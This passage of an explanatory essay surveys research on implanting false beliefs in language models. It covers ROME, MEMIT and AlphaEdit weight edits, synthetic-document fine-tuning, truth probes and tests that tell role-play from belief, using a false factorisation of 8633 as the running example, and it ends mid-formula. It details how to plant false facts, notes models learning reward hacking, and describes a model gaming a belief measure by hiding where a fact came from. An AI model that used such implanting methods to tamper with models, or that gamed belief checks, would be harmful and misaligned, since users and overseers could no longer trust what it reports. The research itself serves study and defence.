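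The true product of 79 × 107 is 8453, so an editor who wants a working multiplier to return 8633 has to add 180 somewhere in the calculation. Suppose the editor makes 79 × 7 come out as 733 instead of 553. Then 7900 + 733 = 8633, but 79 × 17 also comes out wrong, as 1523 instead of 1343, and so does the price of seven 79-euro tickets. Corrupting the last-digit rule for 9 × 7 would be even worse, because a great many other products use it, including 89 × 97.

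The damage would also extend to other ways of posing the same calculation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare sums, lines of Python and word problems. They identified the neurons that mattered most for each format and selected those common to all three. When they replaced the activations of these shared neurons with average values, performance dropped sharply in every format. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

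The researchers also repaired mistakes. Llama-3-8B got 97 percent of multiplications right in Python but only 75 percent as plain arithmetic and 65 percent as word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed over 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations fixed almost none. The same method could in principle undo a temporary edit, since activations from one clean run might be enough to restore the right product.

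Naganna and colleagues used only answers below 1,000, because their models treat each such number as a single token. A product like 8633 takes at least two tokens, so the models might handle it differently. All these studies also used fairly small or older models, not the strongest models of 2026.

Corrupting a model's multiplication might do little damage outside arithmetic, so the model could still write fluently while getting invoices wrong. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found little overlap between the components that five models use for language tasks and those they use for arithmetic, although it used only one method to find them and only English prompts. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation served that operation alone, so broken multiplication might leave some addition intact.

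An editor could avoid most of this by adding an exception instead of changing the method. In the MLP formula, the exception is a new neuron whose pattern k matches only 79 and 107 together and whose output v makes 8633 more likely. Other products would stay the same. But the exception stores a falsehood and leaves the method working, so the model would still get 8453 if it added 7900 and 553. The editor would need another exception to block that sum, and more for every other way of splitting up the calculation.

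A false belief about a capital city is easier to maintain than one about the factors of 8633. A model can work out the factors from the number itself as long as it can multiply. It can't infer Paris's country from the name, so a model with altered weights has to find the truth in another memory or an outside source.

### What else would have to change

Even if the model never multiplies 79 by 107, other beliefs depend on the factors. Here are some that an editor would have to change:

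| Question about 8633 | With 89 × 97 | With 79 × 107 |
|---|---|---|
| What is its smallest prime factor? | 89 | 79 |
| What is 8633 ÷ 89? | 97 | Not a whole number |
| What remainder does it leave when divided by 79? | 22 | 0 |
| What remainder does it leave when divided by 107? | 73 | 0 |
| What is 97/8633 in its simplest form? | 1/89 | 97/8633 |
| What is the next number divisible by its smallest factor? | 8722 | 8712 |
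| How can 8633 tiles fill a rectangle with more than one row? | 89 by 97 | 79 by 107 |
| Which two squares differ by 8633? (apart from 4317² and 4316²) | 93² and 4² | 93² and 14² |
| How many whole numbers from 1 to 8633 share no factor with it? | 8448 | 8268 or 8448 |

The false belief quickly leads to other contradictions. Both pairs of factors have the midpoint 93, so their products are 93² − 4² and 93² − 14². The false belief requires these products to be equal, and therefore 16 to equal 196.

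The last row has two false answers because there are two ways to calculate it. For primes p and q, the count is

(p − 1)(q − 1) = pq − (p + q) + 1.

With the true factors, 89 and 97, both sides give 8448. With the false ones, 79 and 107, the left side gives 78 × 106 = 8268, but the right side still gives 8633 − 186 + 1 = 8448, because both pairs add up to 186. This number determines the secret key in the RSA example above. A program that uses the left side gets the wrong key and garbles its notes, while one that uses the right side gets the correct key from the false factors and runs without an error. Which consequences reveal the edit can therefore depend on which formula a programmer chose long before.

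Some beliefs that depend on the factoring result are about the model's past rather than the number. If its memory records that it found 89 by trial division, it should also record that 79 had already failed. If it ran a program, the log should contain the program's output. Code it wrote yesterday may have 89 and 97 hard-coded. Soares's imagined AI deliberately creates more of these dependencies by making much of its later thinking depend on the factors.

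The editor also needs to leave unrelated beliefs alone, but in arithmetic these can't be cleanly separated from the dependent ones. A model calculating the total cost of some tickets might use the fact that 7 × 79 = 553, which has nothing to do with 8633 in that context but is one step away from disproving the false factors. Leaving that fact unchanged lets the model find the contradiction, while changing it makes the model get the ticket total wrong.

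## Can an edit to the weights replace a single fact?

Model-editing methods create exceptions much like the extra neuron for 79 and 107, but they usually change existing weights instead of adding neurons. Researchers have mostly used them on facts about people, places and companies. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), which can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle.

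### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues first used a method they called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activations. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one saved activation to see how much of the lost probability returned.

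Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came from the MLP steps, not attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later moves the result to the position where the model outputs the answer.

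### Writing one new entry into the table

ROME treats the second half of an MLP as a table of keys and values. In the MLP formula above, a number from each neuron multiplies that neuron's output vector. If k now stands for the list of all these numbers, and the columns of a matrix W are the output vectors, the layer's output is Wk. Here k is the key for the subject, and Wk is the value that the table returns. (They are separate from the keys and values in attention.)

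To find k, the editor runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the neurons' numbers at the last token of the name. The editor then searches for a value v that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The last step is to calculate the new weights:

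W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired output for this subject and the layer's current output. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, so C records which directions ordinary keys tend to lie along. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W'k equals v. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

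For any other key x, the output becomes

W'x = Wx + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The number s measures how much x overlaps with the edited key k. It is 1 when x is k and 0 when the edit doesn't affect x.

Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the new matrix W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third column of this table gives the results. The last column uses a different C, with rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), as if keys along (0.6, 0.8) were especially common in the Wikipedia sample.

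| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C as the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

With the identity matrix, the edit doesn't change the output for (0, 1) but does change the output for (0.6, 0.8), because that key overlaps with the edited one. With the second C, the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes little, but the output for (0, 1) now changes. An editor therefore has to decide which keys matter most, and does so by choosing the sample text.

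### Near-perfect scores on the standard tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts they had built. They made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The false answer became more likely than the true one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent when they rephrased the prompt. They also asked about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other landmarks in Seattle when the edit was about one of them. The right answer was more likely than the false one for 78.9 percent of these, compared with 83.0 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, taught it the false answers just as reliably but lowered the score on similar subjects to 10.3 percent.

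The edits also affected longer passages of text. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This fit the new field, but the achievement was made up.

ROME edits work in one direction only. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so the editor has to change that separately. Similarly, editing what the model gives as the factors of 8633 would not change its answer when asked to multiply 79 by 107.

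### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer it calculates

Δ = RKₙᵀ(C₀ + KₙKₙᵀ)⁻¹,

where Δ is the change to the weights, the columns of Kₙ are the keys of the edited subjects, R holds the differences between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ plays the same role as C. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists that the new fact fits exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new facts and old ones. In the two-number example, with C₀ as the identity, a single layer would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the new value.

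After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still made the false answer more likely than the true one for 98.9 percent of the original prompts and 88.6 percent of rephrased prompts. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, scored about 50 percent on both measures, and its performance had begun to degrade at 32 edits.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), protects old memories more strictly. It permits changes only in directions that the sample keys don't use, so the output for those keys stays the same. If (0.6, 0.8) were the only key to protect in the example, its output would not change, but the output for (0, 1) would move to (0.75, 0.25). If the sample keys used both directions, AlphaEdit could not make any edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, so some are usually unused.

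### Do related facts change too?

If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, that test whether edits carry over to consequences like this. It also mentions a later benchmark, QAEdit, which showed that edits can work less well when people ask natural questions and the model answers in its own words.

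Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured both problems. They let the edited models write freely and had a larger model judge whether the answers meant the right thing. One of their test models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They compared weight edits with SCR, a method that stores new facts as text and shows the relevant ones to the model. These are the scores out of 100:

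| Method | Edited fact | Rephrased question | Related facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, one edit | 36 | 42 | 18.0 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43 | 24 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| SCR, one new fact | 85 | 84 | 41.9 | 15.5 |
| ROME, after the full series | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, after the full series | 46 | 35 | 7.6 | 8 |
| SCR, after the full series | 90 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

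Even a single edit scored far below the near-perfect results reported in earlier work. Related facts were harder still, and SCR also got most of them wrong, even though the new fact was in the text. This suggests that part of the difficulty is inferring what follows from the new fact, rather than storing it.

Ren and colleagues also found that in some cases the edited model produced the intended next word but then reasoned its way back to the old fact. In others, it invented a plausible explanation for the new fact.

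These are small models, and AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on its settings. The scores don't show how well the same methods would work on the largest models of 2026.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's default layer comes from causal tracing averaged over many facts. For GPT-J, it is layer 6. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing doesn't identify the best layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers other than the one where tracing suggested the model stored it.

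Meng and colleagues had reported closer agreement between the layers that tracing highlights and the layers where edits work best. Their edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at around layer 18, which is in the middle range found by tracing. Both findings can be true, because the middle layers may be good places to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't reveal the best layer for editing it.

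The two experiments also measure different things. Tracing looks for an activation that can bring the true answer back, whereas an editor needs a place from which a new vector can outweigh the true answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed from a layer that contributes little to the original memory. The successful edit then proves only that the layer can influence the answer, and the true fact may still be stored somewhere else. (Finding the edit is a separate problem, and ROME makes it easier: Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer.)

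### One mask that undoes many edits

If an edited model still contains the true fact, it should be possible to recover that fact without knowing it in advance. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* with GPT-2 XL, a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

The researchers used ROME to make 3,000 separate edits, each producing its own altered copy of one weight matrix. They then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, where a one keeps the edited weight and a zero deletes it. They trained the mask to make the true answer more likely than the false one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other output close to the original. The same mask had to work for all 3,000 edits, so it couldn't specialise in any one.

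The mask reversed 82 to 90 percent of the edits it was trained on, depending on the model and the editing method, and 68 to 82 percent of edits to new facts of the same kinds. The ROME masks deleted 10 to 15 percent of the weights in the edited layer. Without further training, they also reversed 77 percent of edits to new kinds of facts in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama.

Suppose an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. A mask trained on other facts contains no information about radium, so if applying it brings back the answer "radium", that information must still be stored in the rest of the model. Where the mask worked, this is good evidence that the edit suppressed the old fact without erasing it. However, the fact may have survived only in other layers, not in the one that was edited.

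Holmov and colleagues also studied how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then picked up this unusually strong signal, while the later MLPs changed little. The original model gave the true answers an average probability of 4.5 percent, while the edited model gave the false ones 87 percent. The change in Llama was much smaller, and its surge in attention came only in later layers. Applying the mask removed the surge in both models.

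When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while ROME was making an edit, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that the edits need this mechanism. That is probably true of most of them, but more than a third still succeeded, so ROME must sometimes change the answer another way.

These results cover only ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit might leave less of the old fact behind, but its rule protects existing memories, and there is no particular reason to expect it to erase one.

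### Damage from repeated edits

A single ROME edit can sometimes break a model. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. One edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to more than 21 million in the worst case they list. Perplexity rose by less than one point in Llama and Qwen.

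Repeated edits are riskier. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits, one at a time. The model lost just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but each MEMIT edit was also less likely to work initially.

Ren and colleagues tested how well the DeepSeek model solved maths problems after its weights were edited. Its average accuracy fell by only 2.74 points after 10 ROME edits, but was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused very little loss even after 100 edits. AlphaEdit is therefore the safest of the weight-editing methods for a model that needs to keep its ability to reason, though the edits often didn't carry over to related facts.

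Their explanation starts from the fact that a model uses some directions in its activations much more strongly than others. They measure the effect of an edit along one direction as

R = √n |c| / σ,

where n is the number of sample inputs, c is the change that the edit causes along that direction, and σ is the direction's singular value, which measures how strongly the samples use it. Since σ/√n is the typical size of the original signal, R is the size of the change relative to that signal. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ ranges from about 303 down to 0.0000076. The same absolute change is therefore about 40 million times larger, relative to the original signal, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If 100 edits all push the same way, their effects add up to 100 times that of one.

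A large relative change in a weak direction does harm only if the model uses that direction, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning. They do find that edits are less reliable when R is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit the correlation is only −0.20 and not statistically significant. The theory may therefore explain why ROME and MEMIT fail, but it is less useful for explaining AlphaEdit's weaknesses. Ren and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

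Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found a more practical cause in the Wikipedia text that editors use to calculate C. Wikipedia contains many facts about people and places but relatively little arithmetic or computer code, so keys for maths can end up poorly protected, like (0, 1) in the last column of the first table.

Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2. The edited model solved 35.2 percent of a set of school maths problems when C was computed from Wikipedia text, and 48.5 percent when C was computed from the mixture of text that had trained the model. Most companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers also had models generate the sample text themselves, starting each passage from one random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 percent of the problems with this self-generated sample and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia. Much of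 the damage to maths ability therefore seems avoidable, at least with AlphaEdit.

### Has anyone edited a mathematical fact?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts that a model can only remember. Meng and colleagues didn't test ROME on numerical knowledge, and they list mathematical knowledge among the things their MEMIT work doesn't cover.

In *DUnE*, Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023) did edit arithmetic, but only with true statements. They wrote 1,065 word problems that depend on 184 calculations, such as 54 × 76 = 4104. In one, a shop owner buys 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen. To make the edits, they used fine-tuning and several ways of supplying the calculation as text, but not ROME or MEMIT.

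Fine-tuning barely helped. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 43.0 percent of the problems both before and after it, and Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-weight model, improved only from 8.6 to 11.6 percent. When the researchers put the right calculation in the prompt, their scores rose to 82.3 and 95.5 percent. GPT-4 solved 90.0 percent without the calculation and 96.2 percent with it.

Teaching a model a false product would be a harder test than teaching it a true one. A model that learns 54 × 76 = 4104 gets the same answer when it multiplies, so its memory and its arithmetic agree. If it learned the false product 79 × 107 = 8633, they would conflict, and the experiments in *DUnE* can't show which answer the model would give.

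Mathematical rules may also be harder to edit than single facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 200 rules from mathematics and science, each written as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. Existing editing methods often change one form of a rule without changing the others. Causal tracing suggests this happens because the forms depend on different layers. The paper proposes an extension of MEMIT that edits each form separately.

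To edit 8633 with ROME, the editor would use the number as the subject, find the key at its last token, and search for a value that makes "79 × 107" the likely answer to a question about its factors. Judging by the results for other facts, this would probably work for a direct question. It might also affect numbers with similar keys, such as 8643, just as the edit to (1, 0) disturbed (0.6, 0.8).

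The question "What is 79 × 107?" doesn't contain 8633, so the model would probably not use the edited entry and could still calculate 8453. With MEMIT, the editor could add this product and some other consequences as separate edits. Fine-tuning on many invented documents that take the false fact for granted is an attempt to cover more of them. A better choice of C would make the conflict worse, because it would protect the model's ability to multiply, which it needs to discover the error.

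## Does an edited model believe the new fact?

Standard editing tests mostly check the direct answer and a few rephrasings, so a model could score well by reciting "79 × 107" without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

### Three tests of belief depth

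One of their false claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believes this should use it even when nobody mentions the temperature. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The false claim affects that estimate only through how long the ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

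A belief should also survive a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. In a separate experiment, they gave a reasoning model more time to think.

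The last test uses probes to check whether the model represents the false claim in the same way as true statements. Their truth probe calculates

P(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector of activations at the last token of a statement, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on 200 simple statements that had nothing to do with the implanted facts, such as whether a named thing is a company or a plant. They then gave it the true and false claims about cakes. The implant passed only if the probe labelled 450°F true and 350°F false.

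### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

The method that did best on these tests is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on thousands of invented texts that take the false claim for granted. For the cake claim, it works like this:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives reasons and supporting details (bakers in this world also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract).
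2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them in full.
3. The language model criticises and revises each document. The most useful revisions make the documents agree with the description and state the claim more directly.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted topic in unrelated conversations.
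5. They train the model to predict this text, but not the tag. They use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so one claim takes about 20 million tokens of invented text, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in distant inferences. Varied documents make the model use the claim in many settings during training. This may explain part of their advantage over ROME and related methods, which write a fact into the weights as a link between a subject and an answer.

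### Prompting, weight editing and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit.

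| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in tasks and distant inferences | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Challenge and self-criticism | Belief drops sharply | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads as true | Performs poorly | Mostly reads as true |
| Probe trained to catch implanted facts | Caught | Caught | Caught, except for the most plausible claims |

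One of the false claims was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 percent to 48. They had rejected it. When the researchers warned the models about false fine-tuning, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one, including the percentages.

More reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. One transcript includes the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the final answer is 450°F. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

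The ordinary truth probe seems too easy a test. It classified prompted claims as true even though the prompted models abandoned them under pressure, so it probably responds in part to whatever is presented as true in the current context. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all the invented events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated shortly before.

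The probe catching a claim in this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements and some to hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to how normal or expected something sounds. The invented documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have responded to that.

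These were all isolated factual claims, and a belief meant to change a model's character may be harder to implant. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) applies versions of the same tests to beliefs about reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get a high score. Despite document fine-tuning, models that learned to reward hack developed broader misbehaviour.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

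Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by plausibility. Five concerned events after the model's training data ends, five concerned events shortly before, and five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. They called the other nine "egregious" because they contradict basic knowledge. (The cake claim is one of these, although it held up fairly well in the reasoning example.)

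The egregious beliefs were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage containing it. These beliefs also needed more varied training. For one false claim about a programming convention, training on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, for the same number of steps, cut the rate of false answers to open questions from 80 to 50 percent. Using fewer documents had little effect on the more plausible claims.

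Warnings had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers added a notice to every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others.

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-way choice. It explained nearly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures. Asking the model to judge each claim's plausibility was much less informative.

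### What this means for 79 × 107

One of the nine egregious claims was that arithmetic varies with time and place, so that 2 + 2 has different answers in different locations and π drifts between 3.14 and 3.17. Slocum and colleagues discuss results only for the egregious group as a whole. Those results suggest that a belief in this claim would be fragile, but they don't show how well the model could still add.

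A false factorisation differs from a claim such as "arithmetic varies from place to place", which conflicts with almost everything a model has read about mathematics but which a model could accept while still calculating that 2 + 2 = 4 here. The claim that 8633 = 79 × 107 conflicts with very little that a model is likely to have memorised, and it looks about right. The original model might therefore give it a fairly high probability before doing any calculation, which would make it easy to implant. Once the model multiplies the two numbers, the claim becomes as egregious as any on the list.

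The documents would also be difficult to write. A writer describing a world with inverse-cube gravity can invent a mechanism that keeps the year at its normal length, but can't invent one that makes 7900 + 553 equal 8633. The writer would have to leave out the calculation or risk damaging the model's arithmetic.

Qwen's resistance to longer reasoning is weak evidence here, because two lines of multiplication disprove this claim, while none of the six claims in that experiment can be disproved by a short calculation. In a more relevant experiment, the model received a simulated web search result with the true account, which greatly reduced its belief in the implanted claims. A false search result swayed the original model similarly, so the models were responding to any authoritative text, true or false. A calculator that returned 8453 would probably have a similar effect.

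The model might also explain the calculation away. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that contradicted an implanted belief, models often kept the belief and offered vague remarks about nuance. A model could likewise multiply 79 by 107, get 8453, and decide it had made a mistake. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but the most likely result of document fine-tuning is still a model that gives the false factors readily, uses them in related tasks, and drops them when it writes out the multiplication.

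### When the old answer is still there

A more basic problem with weight editing is that an edited model may produce the new answer in free text but not select it when offered a choice between the old answer and the new one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "surface compliance" in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They edited 1,000 facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 using three weight-editing methods (AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit), then showed the model both answers side by side and told it to choose from its own memory.

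The next table gives the percentage of new answers under each scoring method. "With hints" means the tester supplies the earlier tokens of the new answer while the model predicts the next one. For 8633, the model would already see "79 ×" when predicting "107".

| Method | With hints | Exact answer without hints | Another model as judge | Choice between old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
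| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed the model's choices. Probabilities can be just as misleading. Gu and colleagues measured how far an edit favours the new answer as

Δ = log P(new answer) − log P(old answer).

The average for RLEdit was 8.17. If these are natural logarithms, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one. Yet the model chose the old answer more than half the time when it saw both.

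AlphaEdit did much better, although it failed the belief-depth tests. Those tests were harder, since working out a bakery's maintenance budget demands much more than choosing the right name from two options. Gu and colleagues also edited short, single facts, the kind AlphaEdit is designed for. Even so, its edits were easy to override. When the researchers showed the edited model a passage supporting the old answer, it chose the new one only 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent for the unedited model.

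These first edits replaced the model's own answers with the dataset's correct ones. In a second round, the researchers edited the same facts to make them false, which is closer to tampering. The model then chose the false answer 56.6 percent of the time with AlphaEdit and about 8 percent with the other two methods. Some of the drop from the first-round scores may come from editing the same facts twice. When a third round restored the correct answers, no method returned to its first-round score.

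The study covers one dataset and models of up to 8 billion weights. Seeing the old answer among the options may help the model recall it, so the test probably understates what the edit achieved. If the edited fact is a factorisation, a model that chooses 89 × 97 over 79 × 107 may have kept the old memory, or it may have multiplied the numbers. The earlier test with similar numbers such as 8549, without written working, could help distinguish these two explanations.

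### Belief or role-play?

A model might also pass these tests by acting as if the new fact were true without believing it. Language models readily treat a statement in a prompt as an instruction to act this way, and further training could teach the same habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about document fine-tuning, and adds that checking whether a model believes an implanted fact is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes. Researchers therefore can't use fine-tuning to produce a model whose beliefs they know for certain.

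Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by comparing their models with one they had told to pretend. The pretending model did well on direct and multiple-choice questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claim. Training a model while it role-plays seems to leave its own beliefs unchanged, so ordinary document fine-tuning is unlikely to work through role-play.

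Another way to distinguish belief from pretence is to make the false answer harmful. Developers train most models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending has a reason to stop, while a model that believes the claim doesn't know its answer is harmful. In these scenarios, the pretending model stuck to the false claim much less often than the document-trained model. Slocum and colleagues report this gap for the subtle falsehoods and the events before the cutoff, but not for the egregious claims.

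The remedy works only if the model will break character to avoid harm, which may not be true of every model or scenario. It would also work badly for arithmetic. If a user says that a hospital will lose its records if the factors of 8633 are wrong, even a model that sincerely believes the false answer has a good reason to check it, and will find the error. Giving up the false answer would therefore not show whether the model had believed it.

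In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe any new fact placed there. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. But under repeated pushback from a user, these beliefs were weaker than those produced by fine-tuning on a single fact.

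For the internal check they used a Jacobian lens, which translates the middle of a calculation into words. At layer l it computes

scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ),

where hₗ is the residual stream, Jₗ is a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the last one, "norm" is a rescaling step, and U converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model answered. They came up often when the original model processed a false fact, and rarely in a model that had been through document fine-tuning on that fact. The new model resembled the second of these.

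This is evidence that the model does not privately mark the claim as false. It is weaker evidence against role-play, because a model in character might represent the claim as fiction or as a hypothetical, and those words were not on the list. A low score could also mean that the model has become worse at recognising falsehoods in general. Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning a model on a single fact damaged its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. However, the fine-tuned models still recognised false facts that they had not been trained on.

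The researchers also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, almost to the level of single-fact fine-tuning on some of them. But they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. A model could earn the same reward by believing the fact or by learning not to mention where it came from.

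## Can editing activations change what a running model takes to be true?

An editor can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model is working. This requires no retraining of the model, takes effect at once, and affects only the run in progress. The editor can push the activations in a chosen direction, which is steering, or overwrite some of them with activations from another run, which is called activation patching. (The Surgeon in latent adversarial training makes edits of the same general kind.)

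### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv,

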